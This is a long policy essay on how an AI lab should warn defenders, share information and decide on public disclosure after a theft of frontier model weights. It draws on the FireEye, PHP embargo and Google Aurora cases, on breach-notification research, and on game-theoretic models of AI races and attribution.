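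FireEye released countermeasures without knowing whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them. Its chief executive told Congress in February 2021 that the company had seen no evidence of anyone using them (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). The countermeasures may have helped, but the tools were also less valuable than the NSA's, because they contained no attacks on unknown flaws and many of them were already public.

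General Paul Nakasone, who then ran the NSA, said the information FireEye shared privately with the agency had helped it uncover a much larger Russian operation. The intruders had worked from internet addresses inside the United States, where the NSA could not watch them. FireEye also found that the spies had got in by hiding code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used business program. It told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day.

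Even with this much help, defenders were slow. Two weeks after the announcement, the security company Qualys (2020) counted 7.54 million places in its customers' systems that were still open to the FireEye tools or had the compromised SolarWinds software. Eight flaws accounted for 99.84% of them, and fixes for all eight already existed. Qualys sells products that find such flaws, so it had a reason to publicise a large number. Still, with the problem so concentrated, a warning that lists the eight most urgent repairs is more likely to work than a general instruction to update everything.

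A lab could copy FireEye's timing and publish help along with the news, but it would need a different kind of help. FireEye's countermeasures worked because the stolen tools were fixed code that a security product could recognise. A stolen model can write a new attack each time, so the lab has to help people repair the flaws the model would use.

### Can a limited circle keep a secret?

Restricted warnings work only if recipients keep them secret for long enough. Two cases from 2026 suggest that recipients may do this for some weeks, but not reliably.

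Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 companies in April 2026, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their own systems before a wider release. A few members of a private chat group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The members had been using Mythos regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg reported their access on 21 April. They showed the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

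This was unauthorised use, not a theft of weights. The model stayed on computers where Anthropic or its supplier could cut off the group's access, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, said China must already have gained access too, but that was a guess.

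Lindner's stronger point is that 40 companies can mean thousands of people, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose a lab warns 40 organisations, and 50 people at each read the warning. If each of those 2,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. If only two people at each organisation read it, the chance falls to about 8%. A lab should therefore address a restricted warning to named people and ask them not to forward it.

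The companies testing Mythos also had an interest in hearing about the intrusion before it became public. Infinum, a software agency, points out in *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached* that Anthropic had not said publicly whether it told these companies directly. Anthropic may well have done so without Infinum, an outside commentator, knowing.

The other case concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. PHP's developers had known about a serious flaw since an audit in 2024, but could not agree on how to fix it without breaking other software. In August 2026 an outside review involving AI companies warned of that flaw and another one, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers prepared fixes confidentially and planned to release them at 2pm GMT on 21 October.

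*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 20 October, the day before the scheduled patch, a Hacker News user posted the flaws' reference numbers and said that attackers could use the flaws to take over servers. The user got the release date wrong and overstated the severity score. The user had not known the information was restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

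A company with advance notice of the flaws also acted early. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, accused the software supplier Chainguard of releasing fixes before the agreed time. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that there were reports of attackers already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official fixes. A single attempt is weak evidence that the flaws had leaked, but it gives Lorenc's worry some basis.

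The leak did less harm than many had feared. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its EU counterpart, CERT-EU, told organisations to prepare, and CERT-EU suggested disconnecting exposed systems that couldn't be patched immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that widespread exploitation attempts began soon after the release, but Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

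Timing explains much of this. The news got out about a day before the fixes were due. If it had leaked in August, website owners would have been at risk for weeks with no fix to install. A lab should therefore first tell the few people who can write a fix, then tell others as the fix nears completion.

### Existing duties to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires a US intelligence agency to warn the intended victim, or the people responsible for protecting them, when it has credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. This duty to warn applies whether or not the victim is American. The agency can waive it in some cases, for example if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or operations.

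The directive applies to agencies, not to companies such as AI labs. A theft of weights would not normally trigger it, because nobody has yet threatened anyone in particular. If the NSA later learned that the thief planned to disable equipment in a particular hospital, it would probably have to warn that hospital. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, campaigners sued to learn whether US agencies had known of a threat to him, and the courts let the agencies refuse to say whether they held any records.

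CISA has a duty that fits a theft better. Under CIRCIA, when it receives a required report about a continuing threat, it must immediately look for technical details it can pass to other defenders without naming the victim. Those details will help defenders recognize traces of a break-in, but the duty does not clearly require CISA to tell anyone what a stolen model can do.

American courts have sometimes required private parties to warn strangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court declined to extend this duty to threats against the public at large. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and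 he then killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents.

A lab would rely on *Thompson*, since the possible victims of a stolen model are even harder to identify than those in that case. A judge might rule differently if the lab's carelessness had let the thief in, because the lab would then have helped create the danger. Labs should not count on either ruling when they plan.

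Other notification duties mostly protect those who already deal with the company. Data breach laws cover people whose personal records have been taken. The EU's NIS2 directive makes cloud providers and many other companies tell customers how to protect themselves from a significant cyber threat. Neither would require the lab to warn a hospital that has never bought anything from it.

The labs have promised little beyond this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed their commitments as of November 2025. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to the public. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's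 promises depend on what a model can do, not on whether someone has stolen it, and they don't include warning the people who would face a stolen model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Labs have a better arrangement for warning one another. Under the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025, they share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as tricks that get around their safety rules;
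- threats of unauthorised access to models or interference with them, including who the attackers are and how they work;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A theft of weights fits the agreement well. The lab could share the traces the intruder left as threat information and describe the stolen model's dangerous abilities. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks, preparing for incidents and fixing their own weaknesses. This limit should make a lab more willing to share with rivals, and the 2015 information-sharing law adds protection from lawsuits while it remains in force.

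The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute said the details of how the agreement works in practice are unclear. Outsiders so far have little basis for judging how well it would work in an emergency.

The agreement has gaps as a way of warning downstream defenders. It covers only the Forum's members, so xAI and the Chinese labs would not receive warnings through it. The published list of permitted uses does not include passing a warning to a hospital or a software maintainer. The Forum is exploring ways to share with governments. It should also decide in advance when a member may pass on a warning about a theft, because the lab whose model was stolen might be too busy to answer every request for permission.

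### Would a warning advertise the weapon?

The main argument for a legal duty to warn is that the lab knows what the model can do, and other people would be harmed if it said nothing. A lab that warns others risks lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Mandia made the same complaint about breaches in general, saying "There's not a carrot for the company that goes public". If managers weigh only their own company's interests, they will warn too few people and do it too late.

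The main argument against warning defenders is that a warning also tells criminals that a dangerous model has been stolen. They may try to buy it from the thief or steal it again from a less careful owner. If the lab describes what the model does best, it also gives the thief a list of things to try. This danger is greatest in biology, where a sentence naming a promising method could help someone who never obtains the model. A lab that fears being sued for silence might also report every suspicion, and people who receive ten false alarms will be slow to act on the next warning.

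These dangers are real, but they depend heavily on what the warning contains. The NSA case shows that a company can fix a flaw without revealing why it has become urgent. A lab could send software maintainers a list of flaws without mentioning a theft, as long as it tells them how quickly they need to act. A DNA seller needs to know which orders to examine, but not how the model would help someone use the material. Public advice to update software doesn't need to list the model's abilities.

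A narrow duty to report would therefore be better than silence or a general duty to publish. It would apply when a lab reasonably believes that someone has taken a model and the lab's own tests show that the model has dangerous abilities that public models lack. The lab would tell a designated agency what the model can do, and the agency would have to decide whom to warn and record its reasons. The lab could still report flaws directly to the people who can fix them, since waiting for an official's approval could delay urgent fixes by hours. Officials would sometimes choose badly, but they can compare the theft with other intelligence, and they have less reason than the lab to protect the lab's reputation.

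### What a useful warning contains

When the PHP fixes came out, many website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether they had installed it properly, according to InfoQ. Those are the questions a good warning answers first. A warning about a stolen model should give:

- **The action.** What the recipient should do, in order, and by when. "Install these eight fixes by Friday" is better than "be vigilant".
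- **A way to check.** How to tell whether the organisation is exposed and whether the repair has worked.
- **The confidence.** Whether the lab knows that someone took the model or only suspects it, and when it happened.
- **The ability.** What the model makes easier for an attacker, in only as much detail as this recipient needs.
- **The signs of misuse.** What an attack might look like, if the lab can say, and whom to call on seeing one.
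- **The limits on sharing.** Who else may read the warning and when that restriction ends. Security teams already use a standard set of colour labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red means that only the named recipients may see it.
- **The next update.** A time at which the lab or agency will write again, even if it has nothing new.

The sender should also ask each recipient to confirm that it has acted. NHS Digital set up a formal check of this kind on 12 May 2017, the day WannaCry struck, and asked hospitals to report by midnight whether they had installed a fix released two months earlier.

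## Going public: Google's disclosure of the 2010 Aurora intrusion

A public statement about an attack reaches people whom the sender of a restricted warning might not think to contact, such as victims nobody has identified yet and researchers who may understand the attack better than the victim does. Probably the best-known example is Google's announcement in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Google had already reported the theft privately, so the case shows what public disclosure can add to a confidential report.

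### What Google found and whom it told first

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it about four weeks later in a public statement, *A new approach to China* (2010). Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in the statement that the attack came from China and had also hit at least 20 other large companies. Security researchers later named the campaign Operation Aurora, after a folder name they found in the attackers' software.

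| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2009 | The campaign begins |
| September 2009 | Microsoft learns of the Internet Explorer flaw that the attackers used |
| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects the intrusion |
| 2 January 2010 | Adobe, the software company, learns of an attack on its own network |
| 4 January | The servers controlling the attack go offline |
| 12 January | Google publishes its statement |
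| 14 January | The security company McAfee reports the Internet Explorer flaw, and Microsoft confirms it |
| 21 January | Microsoft releases an emergency fix |
| 22 March | Google stops censoring its Chinese search service |

*Google's secret NSA alliance*, by the journalist Shane Harris (2014), is the fullest account of the weeks before the statement. Harris reports that Google's engineers traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan. A former senior intelligence official told him that Google then broke into that server. A lab should leave this step to the FBI, because American law against unauthorised access has no exception for victims. Google's investigation found evidence that the hackers had got into nearly three dozen other companies.

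Google told the FBI, the NSA and other targeted companies about the intrusion, and was still notifying some of those companies when it published. American officials were unsure that the evidence tied the attacks to the Chinese government, and they thought relations with China were too fragile for a public accusation. Harris reports that James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, learned of Google's plan to go public at a cocktail party the evening before. A State Department spokesman said at the time only that Google had been in contact before the announcement, according to International Business Times' *U.S. and Google take hard line on China Web censorship*. Both accounts can be true, because Google gave the government notice without asking its permission.

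The four-week delay probably also reduced the risk of alerting the attackers. The servers controlling the attack had been offline for eight days when Google published, though nobody established who had shut them down. Some attacks reportedly continued after the statement, into February.

### Google's agreement with the NSA

The NSA needed Google's permission to help examine the break-in. Harris writes that the agency's chief lawyer began drafting a cooperation agreement on the day Drummond wrote the statement. According to officials who knew the terms, Google would supply information about traffic on its networks, and the NSA would tell Google what it knew about foreign hackers. People familiar with the arrangement said it did not let the agency read users' emails.

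Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, received a temporary security clearance and attended a classified briefing, where he learned that government analysts had concluded that a unit of the Chinese army directed the intrusion. Google could not have learned this from a public statement, and it was directly relevant to whether the company should stay in China.

The public never got an official account of the agreement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for records of its dealings with Google in February 2010, and the agency refused to say whether it had any. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal two years later. Judge Brown wrote in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012) that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if a records request could reveal that they had done so. The ruling covers even unsolicited messages from a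 company.

That gives strong legal protection to a lab that contacts the NSA. But the NSA also collects software flaws for its own spying, so Google's customers had a fair interest in knowing what the agency could inspect.

### Which victims spoke

Within minutes of Google's statement, Adobe announced that it too had been a target. Akamai, Juniper Networks and Rackspace also publicly confirmed that they had been targets. Press reports named Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley as other targets. The targeting of Morgan Stanley became known through emails that hackers later stole from a security company.

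Harris argues that Google made it easier for other companies to admit that they had been hacked. That is plausible, but the numbers give it limited support. Counting Google, only about five of roughly three dozen targets are known to have confirmed that they were attacked.

The companies that stayed silent feared losing the confidence of investors and customers, and thought an admission might attract more hackers. They also worried that Chinese officials would shut them out of a fast-growing market. All of these reasons concerned protecting the company rather than catching the attacker.

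### What happened after the statement

Outside researchers corrected the first guess about how the hackers got in. On the day of Google's statement, Adobe happened to release a fix for a serious flaw in its Reader software. Krebs on Security's *Hack Against Google Prompts Search Giant to Stop Censoring Chinese Search Results* (2010) noted evidence that the attackers might have used that flaw. Two days later, McAfee pointed to Internet Explorer instead.

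Microsoft had known about the Internet Explorer flaw since September and had gone more than three months without releasing a fix, but it released one nine days after Google's statement. The publicity almost certainly sped up the fix, partly because the German, French and Australian governments told people to use other browsers until Microsoft fixed the flaw. A private report that spies were using the flaw might also have produced a quick fix, but Microsoft would have had less to lose by waiting.

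The speed briefly exposed ordinary users to an attack that until then only skilled spies had used. Someone uploaded a copy of the attack code to a public analysis site, and it soon appeared in a free hacking toolkit. By 19 January, two days before the fix, the security company Websense had seen malicious websites using the code, though it described this use as limited.

By 13 January, Google was encrypting all Gmail traffic by default, which users previously had to turn on themselves. It later rebuilt staff access so that being on the office network no longer gave a computer special privileges. Many other companies have since adopted this approach, usually called "zero trust". McAfee also drew attention to the systems where companies stored their source code, which one of its executives called "wide open". Aurora was one of several reasons for these changes, and nobody can say how many would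 have happened without it.

On the evening of Google's statement, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked China for an explanation. Steinberg told Harris that the statement let officials discuss the attacks without relying on classified sources. eWeek's *Clinton Pushes Cyber-security in Wake of Google Attacks* reported that in a speech on 21 January, Clinton called for a thorough and transparent Chinese investigation but avoided directly blaming the Chinese government. A victim's evidence can therefore let a government discuss an attack without revealing how its spies work, though accusing a state also has strategic effects.

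China's industry ministry called any suggestion of government involvement "groundless", according to *Google complaint highlights China-based hacking* (2010). The foreign ministry said that China's internet was open and that Google had to obey Chinese law, according to *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google* (2010) by the CECC, a US commission on China. No public Chinese investigation followed.

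Google had linked the attack to its business in China, saying it was no longer willing to censor search results there. On 22 March, an update to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) said the company was redirecting Chinese users to an uncensored service in Hong Kong but planned to keep research and sales staff in China. After officials threatened its operating licence, Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). Most companies that disclose a theft don't challenge a government's censorship in the same announcement, so China's anger at Google is a poor guide to how it would treat a lab that only reported a break-in.

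### What Google left out

Google said only that the hackers had taken "intellectual property". In April 2010, The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'* relayed a New York Times report that the attack had reached the system that lets people sign in to nearly all Google services with one password. Harris describes the system's source code as one of the company's most valuable secrets.

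A more serious omission concerned court-ordered surveillance. Google kept a database for handling court orders that authorised investigators to obtain information about its users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google vs China Update* (2010), an unnamed source told Computerworld the day after Google's statement that the hackers' software had reached a system used to comply with search warrants. Google declined to answer when Wired asked about this.

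In May 2013 the Washington Post reported that the hackers had reached this database. According to Wired's *Hackers Who Breached Google in 2010 Accessed Company’s Surveillance Database* (2013), it held years of surveillance orders, including classified ones from foreign intelligence investigations. The hackers apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents in the United States were under investigation. A former official told the Post that knowing this would let them destroy information and get people out of the country.

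The evidence for this is fairly good but less complete than it first looked. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials, and Google did not confirm the account. David Aucsmith, a senior Microsoft employee, seemed to corroborate it when he said the attackers had been looking for accounts under surveillance. He then explained that he was repeating what he had read about Google, not reporting a Microsoft finding, according to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*. It is also unclear how much the hackers learned, according to Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*.

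Google had legitimate reasons to keep quiet about the database. Companies usually may not reveal secret surveillance orders, and confirming the breach might have warned suspects who had not yet heard about it. The investigators and judges who most needed to know could have been told privately.

Even the private account seems to have been incomplete. The Post reported that Google and the Justice Department argued for months over the department's request for logs and other evidence, a dispute long enough that it could outlast the investigation.

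Google's public statement may have been accurate, but it could mislead readers about the hackers' aims. Google wrote that a primary goal of the attack was to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that it believed the hackers had failed. It said they had seen only limited information, such as subject lines, from two accounts. A reader would reasonably conclude that the hackers had come mainly to spy on activists, but they may also have been protecting Chinese spies.

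The omission also affected a policy debate. In a post written after the Computerworld report, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argued that systems built to give police access to customers' data also attract hackers. It cited a 2004–2005 attack in Greece in which intruders used wiretapping software to listen to more than 100 officials' phones, including the prime minister's. Google's experience was potentially strong evidence for this argument, but for three years the public's only information about it was an anonymous quotation.

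In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company's pure silence does not violate the main securities rule against misleading statements to investors, but that a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, can violate it. A lab would risk such a violation if it announced the theft of "some research files" while knowing that its model weights were stolen too.

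A partial disclosure is reasonable if the missing facts would not change what readers should do. The lab can withhold the route the intruder took until it has closed it, and the details of the model's most dangerous abilities may never need to be public. But the statement should say whether someone has a complete copy of the weights, because that determines how seriously everyone else should prepare. If the lab cannot yet disclose that, it should consider delaying the whole statement. When it publishes, it should say that it is withholding some details and give a date for an update.

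### What publicity can do that a confidential report cannot

The clearest advantage of public disclosure is that it can reach victims the company does not know about. Google could contact only the companies it had evidence about, which it numbered at 20 or more in its statement. Later counts were above 30. Some of the increase may have come from companies that checked their networks after the news, although Google was also still investigating. Once researchers had published the signs of the attack, any company could look for them without waiting to be contacted.

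Outside analysts also worked quickly, but their findings were uneven. McAfee's finding about Internet Explorer proved correct. Other investigators traced the attack to two Chinese schools, both of which denied involvement. A lab that publishes technical details should expect some confident mistakes as well as useful findings, and needs someone to respond to those mistakes.

Publicity can pressure companies to improve their security, even companies that did not disclose the incident themselves. Microsoft is the best example from Aurora. Officials who receive a confidential report can also press a company to improve, but customers and foreign governments cannot if they don't know about the problem.

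Holding a company to account is harder. Google's statement gave journalists and campaigners something specific to ask about, but Google could decline to answer, and the lawsuit over its dealings with the NSA failed. Public disclosure works better as a means of accountability when a body with legal power, such as a regulator or a congressional committee, can compel the company to provide the details it left out.

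### Do breach disclosure laws work?

One case cannot establish what disclosure usually achieves, especially when the company chose to disclose. The best statistical evidence comes from American state laws that require companies to tell people when someone has taken their personal data. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not.

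In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found that identity theft fell by about 2%, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

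The two figures are less different than they appear. According to the published study, breaches caused up to 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known. A 6.1% cut in that share would reduce all identity theft by about 2%.

The data count only reported identity theft. A letter about a breach may lead someone to notice a fraud and report it, so the laws could increase reports while reducing crimes, and the estimate would then understate their benefit. States that passed the laws early may also have taken other measures against identity theft, which would make the estimate overstate the benefit.

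Later researchers have looked at why the effect varies. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes an article by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who used reports to the same commission since 2000. Kesari uses a method called synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that followed a similar trend before the law. He also separates the laws by their content, such as whether companies must notify a regulator, who can enforce the duty and how likely harm must be before it applies. Separating the laws is better than asking whether disclosure laws work in general, because a law that lets the company judge the risk may produce few notices.

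People who receive a notice under a disclosure law can protect themselves, and companies may improve security to avoid losing customers or being sued. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a study of whether the laws make companies act, describes their effectiveness as "far from settled" even after two decades.

These results probably tell us little about stolen weights, for several reasons:

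- **Self-protection.** Someone whose card number has leaked can cancel the card. A hospital cannot cancel a stolen model, and must do the slower work of repairing its systems.
- **The number of cases.** Researchers can study thousands of breaches of personal data. No theft of a closed frontier model is publicly confirmed, so there is nothing to average.
- **The kind of harm.** Identity theft is common and victims often report it. Harm from a stolen model might be rare and severe, and investigators might be unable to link an attack to the model.
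- **The attacker.** Better security stops some criminals and sends others elsewhere. A foreign state that wants one particular model may simply keep trying.

The incentive for companies to improve security is the effect of disclosure most likely to carry over to AI labs. A few large investors and government customers could react strongly to news that a lab's best model had been stolen, so fear of publicity might improve the lab's security more than it improved the average retailer's. The same fear could make managers avoid looking for evidence of a theft. A duty to disclose therefore needs to be paired with a separate duty to keep good logs and search them.

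### A frontier lab and Google in 2010

Like Google, frontier labs hold secrets that a foreign state would want and rely on software that other companies use, so a single flaw in that software could expose many companies. Labs also receive court orders for their users' conversations. After a theft of model weights, investigators should check whether the intruder also accessed the records of those orders, because Aurora suggests that a spy may have more than one purpose.

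Like most of the Aurora victims in 2010, OpenAI's executives disclosed nothing publicly in 2023.

Google was in an unusually good position to disclose the attack, however. It said China was immaterial to its finances, and its founders held enough voting shares to ignore unhappy investors. It could also present the attack as an assault on human rights activists, which won it sympathy. A lab that disclosed the theft of its model weights would mainly be admitting that it had failed to protect something dangerous. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have less reason to fear losing that market than the companies that stayed silent in 2010.

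There are far fewer frontier labs than there were Aurora targets, and a lab could call all its closest rivals in an afternoon. Publicity would therefore be less useful than in Google's case for finding other victims of the same intruder. But it would do more to protect people outside the lab, because a lab cannot disable a stolen model, whereas Google could replace passwords and rewrite the code the hackers had seen.

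A lab that goes public today also has less time to prevent further attacks than Google had. In 2010, other attackers took about a week to start using the Internet Explorer flaw, and then only on a small scale. Attackers now sometimes need only an hour or two after a fix appears. A lab that disclosed an intrusion while a flaw in widely used software was still unfixed could put thousands of other organisations at risk the same day.

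Google also had more freedom over timing, because the SEC's four-day disclosure rule did not yet exist. Managers of a publicly traded lab today would have less choice about whether to disclose an intrusion, and their main decision would be how much to leave out.

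## How revealing a state theft could affect the AI race

When a foreign government steals a model's weights, the lab can disclose the theft without saying which state did it. Disclosing the theft helps people prepare, but accusing a rival state could change how fast both countries develop AI and how many risks they take. The lab can leave that accusation to its government, which should wait until it has strong evidence and has decided how to respond.

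Fear of speeding up the AI race is a weak reason to hide the theft itself, because the thief already knows about it, and so does the lab's government if the lab has reported it.

### Who learns what

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three things an investigator might identify: the machine used in an attack, the person operating it and the adversary ultimately responsible. A lab can sometimes find the machine in its own logs, but attributing the attack to a state usually takes intelligence that only a government has.

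A lab can't fully separate disclosing a theft from attributing it, because so few states could steal a frontier model. If a lab announced a theft without naming a culprit, many readers would immediately suspect China. But officials don't have to act on a suspicion they have never endorsed, whereas a formal accusation puts pressure on them to respond.

Each country could react in a way that makes the race more dangerous or less:

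| Who reacts | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hurries, because its lead has gone | Slows down to secure its systems before training another model |
| Thief | Learns what the victim detected and rushes to use the model | Expects punishment and does not steal again |
| Third states | Start their own programmes or try to obtain the copy | Press for an agreement |

Most of a government's reaction to a theft does not depend on publicity. Once a lab has told its government in confidence, officials can order tighter security, a faster AI programme or both. Publicity adds pressure from voters and legislators, who may want a harsher response than officials had planned. The thief also learns that the theft has been discovered, and third states may hear of it for the first time.

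Hurrying could easily backfire on the victim. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals who fear coming second may keep racing no matter how large a disaster they all risk.

The theft can also make the thief more willing to use a risky technology, whether or not anyone announces the theft. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lagging country that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader avoids using such a technology unless it catches up. Stealing the leader's weights is a quick way to catch up.

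### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams that know more about one another can end up taking more risks. They made these assumptions:

- Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.
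- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would want to change alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

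| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, the teams are bitter rivals and skill matters a lot. Learning a rival's capability raises the risk, because two teams that find they are close both cut corners. In the second column, the teams are less hostile, but shortcuts matter more than skill. Teams that know only their own capability then take large risks, and sharing the information makes the race safer. More competitors can also increase the risk. When everyone's capability is known, adding a third team in the first column raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%.

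### Adding a theft to the model

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.6 and *e* is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

Now suppose the other team steals the leader's weights, which cuts the lead to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider theft, but their rules can be applied to three situations:

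1. **The victim does not know.** It keeps its safety level at 0.75. The thief can win by choosing a level just below 0.55, so the chance of disaster is about 45%.
2. **The victim knows, but the thief thinks it does not.** The thief again chooses just below 0.55. The victim expects this and wins by going very slightly below 0.75, so the chance of disaster stays at about 25%.
3. **Both know, and each knows that the other knows.** The victim's safety level falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

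This looks like a strong argument for confidential reporting, which moves the victim from the first situation to the second. A public statement would then move both sides to the third.

The second situation is fragile, though, because the victim has to predict the thief's choice almost exactly. The thief has to stay mistaken until the race is over, but it might notice new security measures within days. The model also leaves out every harm except a disaster caused by the winner, so it doesn't count the benefit of a warning that helps a hospital prepare for an attack. The example is a better argument for delaying disclosure by weeks than for permanent secrecy.

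### How much luck matters

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two states and a number *m*, called decisiveness, that controls how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins about 60% of the time when *m* is 2 and about 98% when it is 20.

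Public knowledge leads states to compete less when they discover they are far apart, but to cut back on safety when they discover they are close. In the main simulation, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6.

It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology builds on an existing one, as most new frontier models do. But the best model often comes from a different lab than it did a few months earlier, which suggests that luck still matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each state's capability is fixed, and they leave spying and voluntary disclosure to later research.

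Historical cases show why the content of an announcement matters. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, was a real achievement by a close rival, and it also made the Americans hurry.

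A vague announcement that a model was stolen could have the same effect as Khrushchev's boast, because rivals and legislators might assume that the thief had caught up completely. If the thief took an older model, the lab should say so. The thief already knows what it has, so the disclosure reveals little.

### When a victim gains by naming the attacker

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) examines when a victim should publicly accuse an attacker. In its model, an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. A vulnerable attacker might fear retaliation or have a reputation to lose.

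A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always gains by blaming it. If it knows that the attacker is not vulnerable, it should speak only if silence would cost more than a failed accusation. Otherwise it has to rely on *v*, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, and should blame the attacker if *v* is higher than:

*v\** = (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

*C* is the loss from accusing an attacker that can ignore the accusation, *n* is the loss from saying nothing, and *g* is the gain from exposing a vulnerable attacker.

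Suppose *C* is 10, *g* is 6 and *n* is 2. The threshold is 8/16, so the victim should be at least 50% confident before accusing a state. If a newspaper then reports the theft and the public demands a response, *n* might rise to 6, which would lower the threshold to 25%. The government may then accuse a state on the same evidence that was too weak to justify an accusation before the report.

Naming the state responsible probably would not deter the next theft. In Edwards and colleagues' model of cyberattacks and blame, an attacker that is vulnerable to blame still attacks a victim that is sure to blame it if the gain from the attack is greater than the loss from blame. A state would gain much more from a frontier AI model than it would lose from embarrassment or limited sanctions. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely helps the victim deter attacks, and that reducing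 what the attacker gains, or increasing what it loses, works better. Better security at the lab would therefore do more to deter theft than better attribution.

The model treats the victim as a single player, but a lab and its government have different interests. A lab may want to blame a foreign intelligence service because losing to spies sounds better than having poor security. It may want to avoid blaming a state if its insurance policy excludes attacks by states. Neither motive has much to do with who the thief was, so the lab should let the government name the thief.

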